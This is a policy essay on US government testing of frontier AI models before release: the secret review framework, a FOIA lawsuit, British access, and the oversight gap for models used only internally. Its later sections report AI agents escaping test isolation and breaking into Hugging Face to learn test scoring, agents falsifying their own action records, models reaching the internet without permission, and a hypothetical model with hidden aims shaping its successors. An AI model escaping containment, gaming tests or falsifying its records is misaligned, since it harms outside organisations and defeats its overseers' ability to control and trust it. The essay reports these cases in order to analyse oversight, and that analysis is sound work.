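On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been ready by the deadline two days earlier. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official gave no details of the tests, including what they would measure and how the government would report results. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes the official's reply that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

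Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with a larger group, which included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported. Companies without an invitation learned about the contents from the press, and the press relied on unnamed people who had attended or received briefings. Axios published the fullest account:

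| Reported term | What remained unclear |
| --- | --- |
| It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks | What counts as "state-of-the-art" or as a national security risk |
| It excludes open models and does not restrict them after release | Whether a developer could submit one anyway |
| Developers should submit versions as close to release as possible | What happens if the model changes afterwards |
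| Officials from several agencies carry out the review | Who decides if they disagree |
| Models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs | Whose access is limited |
| Trusted partners get early access | Who they are, and whether foreign governments qualify |

The reported definition of a covered model is looser than the one in the order, because officials could disagree about whether a model is "state-of-the-art" more easily than about whether its benchmark score passes a threshold. The framework may use both tests, with developers using the reported definition to judge when to come forward and the benchmark score then determining whether the model is covered.

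The preference for nearly finished models avoids a problem that weakened the o1 test, in which the institutes had an early version with faulty tool use. It also leaves less time to fix anything the testers find.

Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's staff, which would make the restriction a limit on internal use. The word could also mean government employees, since the order requires protection against insider risk.

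Nolan also pointed out that excluding open models, whose weights anyone can download, exempts the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. A voluntary American framework would probably not have obtained those models before release anyway, and CAISI can test them afterwards. The exclusion matters more for American open models. A company can withdraw a closed model or add a filter after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore especially valuable for open models, but the framework reportedly does not provide for it. Some open-model developers also worried that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

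Both supporters and opponents of stronger regulation criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes such rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that the public could see and question the agency's work.

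### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would take effect before the judge decides the case, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

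Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argued that the government had built a "secret de facto regulatory regime". It cited the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had 90 minutes to carry out, and the private arrangement over GPT-5.6. The group wanted a quick answer because developers release models so often that the records could be out of date within weeks. It requested the framework's text, participants, terms and criteria for granting access, but not the benchmark or the threshold.

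Within two weeks, the White House science office released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all the text blacked out, but the pages showed that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework itself, documents naming the trusted partners, records of the legal authority, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The White House had set up GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws, under another section of the order. The government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

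The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. It had to supply an index describing what it withheld, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

- **The framework:** a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
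- **A draft executive order:** seven pages dated 24 May, which the government identified as the record on legal authority.
- **Messages to AI companies:** 28 records dated 25 June to 17 September, nearly all of them emails, that name trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The messages are good evidence that the government has used the process. The first dates from the day the press reported the White House's request about GPT-5.6, five weeks before the framework was ready, and the last from more than six weeks after the framework was ready. The government says it is withholding them because the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. This suggests that developers proposed partners and officials approved them, which fits the "customer by customer" process that Sam Altman described to OpenAI's staff.

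The government relied partly on a national security exemption to withhold the framework. That exemption applies only to properly classified information, yet in August the White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may include secret details such as the threshold. The law also requires agencies to release any part they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. The government says none of the seven pages contains such a part, which is a strong claim because officials had already discussed the document with a group of companies.

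A court can test these claims, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

On 29 September the administration added further voluntary measures, announcing another executive order and an accord with the AI industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. Six companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

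### The dispute over British access

The administration also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release, then reversed this decision, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed the story, described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment.

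The June order may give American agencies access to models before the British institute. The agencies get up to 30 days with a covered model before "other trusted partners" receive it, and the institute would have to wait until then if it counts as a trusted partner. If it does not count, the order does not mention it. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify, and the UK did not answer questions about this, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

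If the White House had already made the request by 1 September, it might explain why the institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release that day. But the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which came at around the same time. Either OpenAI did not follow the request, or the request came later or allowed exceptions.

The US government has some reason to want to test new models before other testers do. A new model may find flaws in its systems, and officials would want to repair them before more people have access to the model. Each additional tester also adds another place from which the model could leak.

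Those reasons support a short head start better than a ban on access before release. If the British institute received models only after launch, developers would lose the chance to fix weaknesses like those it found in GPT-5.6 before the public could exploit them. The White House has withdrawn its informal request, which restores that chance, but it could make the request again.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

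The case for a secret benchmark is fairly strong. Developers could train their models on public questions, and detailed results could show attackers which model to use for which kind of break-in. Even the names of trusted partners are sensitive, because a foreign agency that wanted a restricted model could look for the partner with the weakest security.

Secrecy about the threshold is harder to defend on these grounds. Developers have the clearest motive to keep a model just below the threshold, but the order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Developers may therefore have the information they need to do this, while independent researchers with no model to sell may not. Officials could reply that publishing the threshold would also show foreign governments what level of hacking the United States considers dangerous.

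Nobody outside the process can check whether the threshold is sensible or whether the testers apply it well. If the classified benchmark is as small as the American hacking test of o1, a model near the threshold could fall on either side by chance. A dangerous model could also score below the threshold if testers fail to draw out its full abilities. Readers of the published o1 report could find its inconsistencies and calculate the margins of error, but only the officials involved and the few people they chose to tell could see similar mistakes in a classified assessment.

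In July, models in internal tests at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the complaint, researchers working on defences against this kind of failure could not tell whether the government's review looks for it. By contrast, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published an independent analysis the same day. These reports show that it is possible to disclose a lot about a serious AI attack, but they described a past event, while the government wants to use its benchmark again.

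The arguments for secrecy are weakest for the framework itself, because knowing how long reviews last, which agencies take part, and whether a company can challenge a designation would be of very little help in hacking. Congress needs this information to oversee the programme, and companies outside it need to know how to join. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". There is no public evidence of corruption in the choice of trusted partners, but the public could not detect it if there were, because the names and the selection criteria are both secret.

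Officials could keep the benchmark classified and still publish the procedure, with sensitive passages removed. They could also report each year how many models developers submitted, how many passed the threshold and how long the reviews took. With these figures, outsiders could at least tell whether the process had caught any problems or delayed any releases.

### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

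*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 paper by Mingyan (Iris) Liu for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider in a position to catch a mistake. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous, because it gives the director "such a determination" just after describing the threshold. The phrase could refer to the threshold, to decisions on individual models, or to both. But the order names nobody else to decide on individual models, so Liu's reading is a natural one.

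The director must consult other officials, which provides a partial check. They could challenge the director's view, but they all work in the same administration and do not have to test the model themselves. The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, since designating a model as covered makes it possible for the government to get it before anyone else.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit laboratories that do research mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The appointed centres would assess the models, but government agencies would still make the final decision.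 Federal approval of cloud computing services already works similarly.

An extra assessor would take up time in a review that lasts at most 30 days. Liu considers this manageable because the centres already work under government contracts. Their independence is a bigger problem because, although they have no stake in a developer's success, they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, but a centre may hesitate to tell a regular client that its threshold is wrong. The centres would probably be better at catching a faulty test than at opposing a policy. Their findings would presumably stay classified too, so the public could not see either examiner's work.

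Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a water company, for example, could see whether it qualified. The proposal would not require a new assessor or reveal the benchmark, the threshold or the names of the partners.

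## Models a developer never intends to release

The American arrangements are tied to a planned release. The 2024 memoranda provide for access to major new models before and after they go public, and Executive Order 14409 provides for up to 30 days of access before a covered model goes to trusted partners. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff plans no release, so neither arrangement sets a date for testing it. In the UK, Google DeepMind's 2025 promise of "priority technical access" to its frontier models does not depend on a release, but it is not legally binding. In both countries, the developer decides which models to tell the government about.

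A company might keep a model to itself because it costs too much to run for millions of customers, because competitors could copy its abilities by studying its answers, or because it is more valuable for training smaller models. It might also consider the model too dangerous to sell. Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The pause protects the public from misuse by customers, but a model finished during the pause could spend longer in internal use.

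### How the release date sets the window

Suppose a developer's staff start using a new model on day 0, and the company plans to give it to trusted partners on day 60. The government's 30-day window opens on day 30, when the staff have already been using the model for a month. In general, a release planned for day *R* opens the window on day *R* − 30, as long as *R* is at least 30:

| Planned release to partners | Window opens | Internal use before the window |
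| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 60 | Day 30 | 30 days |
| Day 120 | Day 90 | 90 days |
| None | Never | No limit |

A developer that delays a release to do more of its own testing therefore lengthens the time when only its staff can see the model. If the company cancels the release on day 25, the window for government access never opens, though the staff may keep using the model for years. If it postpones the release on day 40, when officials already have access, the order does not specify whether they keep that access, lose it after 30 days or get a second window later.

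One provision of the order does not depend on a release date. Developers can ask the government to determine whether "model(s) under development" count as covered, according to the text in the Federal Register. A developer could ask on day 0 or earlier, and officials would then know that the model exists and roughly how good it is at hacking. But the developer has to make the request, and the timing of access under a separate provision is still counted back from the release to partners. The framework may explain how the two provisions fit together, but the White House has not published it.

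### The America First Policy Institute's argument

In July 2026 the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) called this gap the "undisclosed-models loophole". It uses "undisclosed models" to mean models that only a company's staff know about and can use. These include models the company is still preparing for sale as well as internal-only models. AFPI's complaint therefore covers both the 30-day wait in the example and the case where the window never opens.

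AFPI estimated that in early 2026 the best undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Companies need weeks to train a new model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it on important tasks, and their staff use it in the meantime. AFPI expects the gap to widen as developers give their strongest models to selected partners before releasing them to the public.

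In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a two-month lead means about a third more ability (2^(2/4.7) ≈ 1.34), and a four-month lead means about 80% more. The strongest models that spring were ahead of the trend, so the difference may have been larger.

The two-month estimate is uncertain because AFPI gave no source for it. AFPI's one example is OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later. This shows that a model can exist long before customers get it, but o3 was publicly known during those months, and officials could have asked to test it.

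According to AFPI, the government has no visibility into the work of Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started, because the company has never released a model. An agreement that gives the government access before public release would not change this until the company had a model to release.

AFPI also pointed out that the June export controls barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5 but would have let them use a stronger successor that the government did not know about.

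It proposed three remedies:

- **Apply the existing framework.** Officials would read "under development" to mean that a developer gives them access as soon as a model equals or beats the best one in the company.
- **Require access.** The president would make top companies submit such models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies, if the models were covered or likely to be.
- **Require or invite regular reports.** Companies would tell the government, perhaps monthly, how capable their best undisclosed models were.

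### Testing one model and ruling out others

CAISI's 40-odd evaluations by May 2026 included tests of state-of-the-art models that "remain unreleased", according to NIST. At least one developer had therefore provided such models voluntarily, so AFPI went too far when it wrote that undisclosed models are "entirely unknown" to the government.

NIST did not say what kind of models they were. A model that "remains unreleased" could be due for launch the following month. The developer could have abandoned it, or given it only to partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It could also be meant only for internal use. Only in that last case would the figure show that voluntary testing reaches models a developer never intends to release.

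A test can establish whether the submitted model can break into a company network. It cannot establish that the developer has no better model, because the developer chose which one to submit. The centre could not settle that larger question by testing more internal-only models, even if it completed 400 evaluations instead of 40.

Financial auditors check that the assets in a company's accounts are real and, as a separate task, look for debts that the company left out. To find those debts, they need evidence from outside the accounts, such as letters from banks. Nuclear inspectors learned the need for both tasks in Iraq, where before 1991 they checked the material that the government had declared but missed an undeclared weapons programme.

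An inspector looking for undeclared AI models could use records of computing power, since training or running a large model occupies many chips. Logs of which models the staff use and private conversations with engineers would also help. NIST's description of the 2026 agreements does not mention any of these. The agreements support "information-sharing", which could include them, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

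Inspectors would also need a rule for what counts as a separate model, because developers save many checkpoints and train variants of each. A company could submit the variant it plans to sell and keep a more capable one for research, without lying about its plans. AFPI warned that developers could avoid the framework by altering a model slightly or by saying they did not intend to release that version.

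### Theft, insiders and faster research

A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. Filters such as Anthropic's classifiers are separate programs, so a thief who copies the weights does not get the filters. The thief can then train away the model's own refusals and end up with something close to the helpful-only version that government testers use.

In September 2026, while preparing to release Astra, OpenAI rated it as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. AFPI worries that a foreign agency could steal such a model before the US government has anything as good to defend itself with. Officials would learn from government testing how well the company needs to guard the model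 and which flaws to repair first, though the testing would not prevent the theft.

Employees could also misuse a model. According to AFPI, staff usually have unrestricted access to the most powerful undisclosed models. AFPI worries mainly about foreign staff. It says that foreign nationals make up over half of the researchers at top AI companies, and that unvetted Chinese nationals make up perhaps as much as 50% of all researchers. But nationality is weak evidence of intent, and an American employee with a grudge or a debt could do the same damage. Unrestricted access is therefore a risk whatever an employee's nationality, though a company can reduce that risk itself by logging what staff do and restricting the most dangerous abilities.

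Faster AI research is a less direct danger. Developers use their best models to build the next ones. AFPI cites Anthropic's report that its staff each produced eight times as much production code in the second quarter of 2026 as on average before 2025. AI wrote more than 80% of it. The amount of code is a poor measure of scientific progress, since much of it may be routine, but the figures show how heavily a company can rely on a model in its own work.

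*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report on the risks of unreleased models from the research group Apollo Research, argued that companies will deploy the most advanced systems internally first and that almost nobody was governing this use. In one of its two scenarios, a company loses control of its AI by assigning AI research to a model with hidden harmful aims, which then influences its successors. In the other, a company gains great power from its internal systems without the public or the government noticing. Officials who tested only the products on sale would miss the model involved in either scenario.

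Because of this possibility, Amodei proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In the timeline above, if the 14 days run from day 0, the model could start this work on day 14, 16 days before the government's window opens. A 60-day wait would give the government a month with the model before that work began.

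### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

Accidents are the best-documented risk of the four, because OpenAI had several in 2026. The most serious was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was running hacking tests on its own models, with reduced safeguards so that it could measure their full ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated with each other. About 700 of them then took part in the break-in. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

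The tests involved several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public two days before the attack began, so the incident was not purely a failure of unreleased models. The other model's name indicates that it was in internal use, but not whether OpenAI ever planned to sell it.

GPT-5.6 Sol had shown a hint of this behaviour in government testing before release, when it set off a security alert at UK AISI during an impossible task. That was one model on one task, whereas OpenAI's tests involved tens of thousands of agents. No public record shows that either government had tested the internal model.

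A week after the attack, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described problems with a model trained to work on tasks for long periods, which may be the same internal model. The company said a limited group of staff had been using the model when they saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited use. Earlier access for government testers might not have helped much if they had used similar tests. Some failures appear only when a model works for a long time on real tasks, and a testing window of a few days leaves little time for that.

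OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* recounts that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet in September. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

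Other developers had similar problems. According to Mascellino, by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

These cases show that a model can affect outsiders even if its developer never releases it to customers. The damage in July depended on which computers the model could reach, whereas release determines who can give it instructions. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests and could not have opted out of them.

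### The argument that harm depends on deployment

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to worry less about unreleased models. They argue that AI affects the world when people build its abilities into products and organisations adopt them, which takes years or decades, so a better model in a laboratory changes little by itself. They also argue that organisations will normally require a system to work reliably on less important tasks before they use it for more important ones. Finally, they argue that many of the best defences belong where the harm would occur. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

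This argument is convincing for harms that need many users. A model that only a few thousand employees can use will not flood the internet with scams, give a stranger instructions for making a weapon or decide who gets a loan. Testing near release is about right for these risks, because that is when the safeguards are ready and the danger to the public begins. An institute with a small staff would also waste effort if it tested every model a company built and soon discarded.

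OpenAI's handling of the long-running model fits their view too. The company gave the model to a limited group, noticed the failures and withdrew it.

The argument works less well for the risks described above. Someone who steals a model can use it before anyone else adopts it. Internal use is also a form of deployment, and probably the fastest, because a model's developers can put it to work on their own systems the day they build it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents got into another company's computers without anyone having granted them access. The damage was limited, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's general scepticism about catastrophe, but the incident happened without a product, a customer or slow adoption.

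### What each remedy would reveal

Proposals to close the gap differ in what they would let officials see:

| Remedy | What officials would learn | What could stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing when internal use begins | What a declared model can do, from about day 0 | Models that the developer does not declare |
| Regular capability reports | How far the company's best model is ahead of its public one | Abilities that the company missed or left out |
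| Evaluators inside the company | Which models staff use, for what, and what goes wrong | Anything outside the evaluators' agreed scope, or that they may not pass on |
| Legal duties with penalties | Whatever the law obliges companies to disclose | Breaches that nobody detects |

### Testing when internal use begins

In the example, AFPI's first two remedies would move the start of government access from day 30 to about day 0. They would also create a period of access to models used only internally. OpenAI's review of a model before staff use it could trigger that access, and a developer with a similar process could use its own review.

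AFPI wants developers to disclose any system that equals or beats the company's best on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development. This threshold could be awkward in practice because a model usually improves throughout training. If a company saves ten checkpoints and each does slightly better than the last, it might have to make ten disclosures. Officials could require a minimum improvement, but then a developer could stop just short of it. Developers also cannot score their own models on a benchmark they are not allowed to see, so either officials would have to test every candidate or companies would have to guess.

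Early results would also be less reliable. The version of o1 that the institutes tested had trouble using tools, which probably lowered its scores. A model on its first day of internal use may have worse faults, so a low score at that stage should not offer much reassurance.

Developers already worry about leaks and about the NSA using their models in its own operations, and these worries would also apply earlier. CAISI would have many more models to test on its small budget.

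The compulsory version also needs a legal basis. The order's section on frontier models cannot be read to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. A duty to submit a model is arguably neither, since the company could keep using the model without waiting for approval. But the president would still need authority from another law, and AFPI does not name one.

### Regular capability reports

Reports would cost less than tests and would cover a company's whole range of models. AFPI suggests that they include benchmark scores, weaknesses in models and infrastructure, and the computing power devoted to undisclosed models. The computing figures would help officials most in finding undeclared models. If a company attributes 80% of its chips to customers, training and declared internal use, officials can ask how it uses the other 20%.

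President Biden's 2023 executive order set a precedent by using the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence, to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The law is unusual in applying to models before anyone outside the company can use them, though the state does not test the models.

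Infrequent reports can miss a model's entire period of internal use. If a company uses a model internally for 60 days before release and describes its current models every 90 days, there is a one-in-three chance that no report falls within those 60 days. Monthly reports would always include the model, though perhaps up to 30 days after internal use began.

The main weakness is that the company writes the report. It may unintentionally understate a model's abilities because its staff did not try hard enough to draw them out. Accurate reports would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies, because they would show exactly how far each American company has got. Some companies may also hesitate over who would read the reports. AFPI lists CAISI among the recipients, and according to PBS News, the centre's officials were reporting informally to the White House by November 2026.

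### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies bring in outside evaluators and give them access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this and had begun working with such evaluators by November. Of the four remedies, this one comes closest to showing whether a company has other models, because evaluators with this access can look up what employees are running and ask them about it.

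METR's work at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack shows what this might involve. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had planned two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions, with the full chain of thought. METR took no payment, though it used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

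The visit also shows the limits of depending on a developer's invitation. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and excluded its own investigation process and planned repairs. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that, except where noted, the removals did not affect its conclusions. METR stood by its findings but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

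Access does not guarantee understanding either. The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read it, and they described those agents as often unreliable. About 7% of the records they assessed contained small passages that the agents under investigation had falsified. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. A permanent evaluator would at least have that time.

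The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September applies to training as well as deployment, and it calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, so governments would not automatically learn what it finds. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding.

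In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should be allowed to set that pace. He points out that Amodei's company is leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it a large stake in how strict the rules are. Embedded evaluators may still be a good idea, but that stake is a reason for someone other than the company to choose them, pay them and receive their reports. A company would then have to trust its most valuable secrets to people it had not chosen.

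### Legal duties with penalties

All the remedies so far can be voluntary, so a company that wants to hide a model can decline to take part or leave that model out. A law can penalize companies that do this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies ways to check what the companies say. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

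SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The protection for employees may matter most for hidden models, because employees are more likely than inspectors to notice one. The maximum fine per violation is small for developers subject to the law's heavier duties, since their annual revenue exceeds $500 million and $1 million is less than 0.2% of it.

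The revenue test also leaves out the company AFPI was worried about. A developer that has never released a model may have almost no revenue, however capable its internal systems are, so it would not have to report on internal use. A threshold based on computing power or measured abilities would cover such a company, but would also cover some developers with few staff to handle the paperwork.

Amodei wants federal legislation that would combine several of these measures: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and government power to block risky training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, also argues for requirements on training. It says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns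 from rewards. But OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls for stronger public testing bodies, still describes the tests as "pre-deployment evaluations".

A power to stop training would cover internal-only models more reliably than any test before release, but it would also do the most damage if officials used it badly. The sudden export controls on Fable 5 give developers some reason to fear such bad use. Singer and colleagues describe a more general dilemma for governments, which may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Singer and colleagues see reporting duties as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules.

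The UK Parliament could require companies to submit the models they sell in the UK for testing, and it could probably impose duties on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. It would have much less power over a model that runs only on American servers for an American company's staff. To test those models, the British institute would still need an invitation from the developer, and the US government would have to not object.
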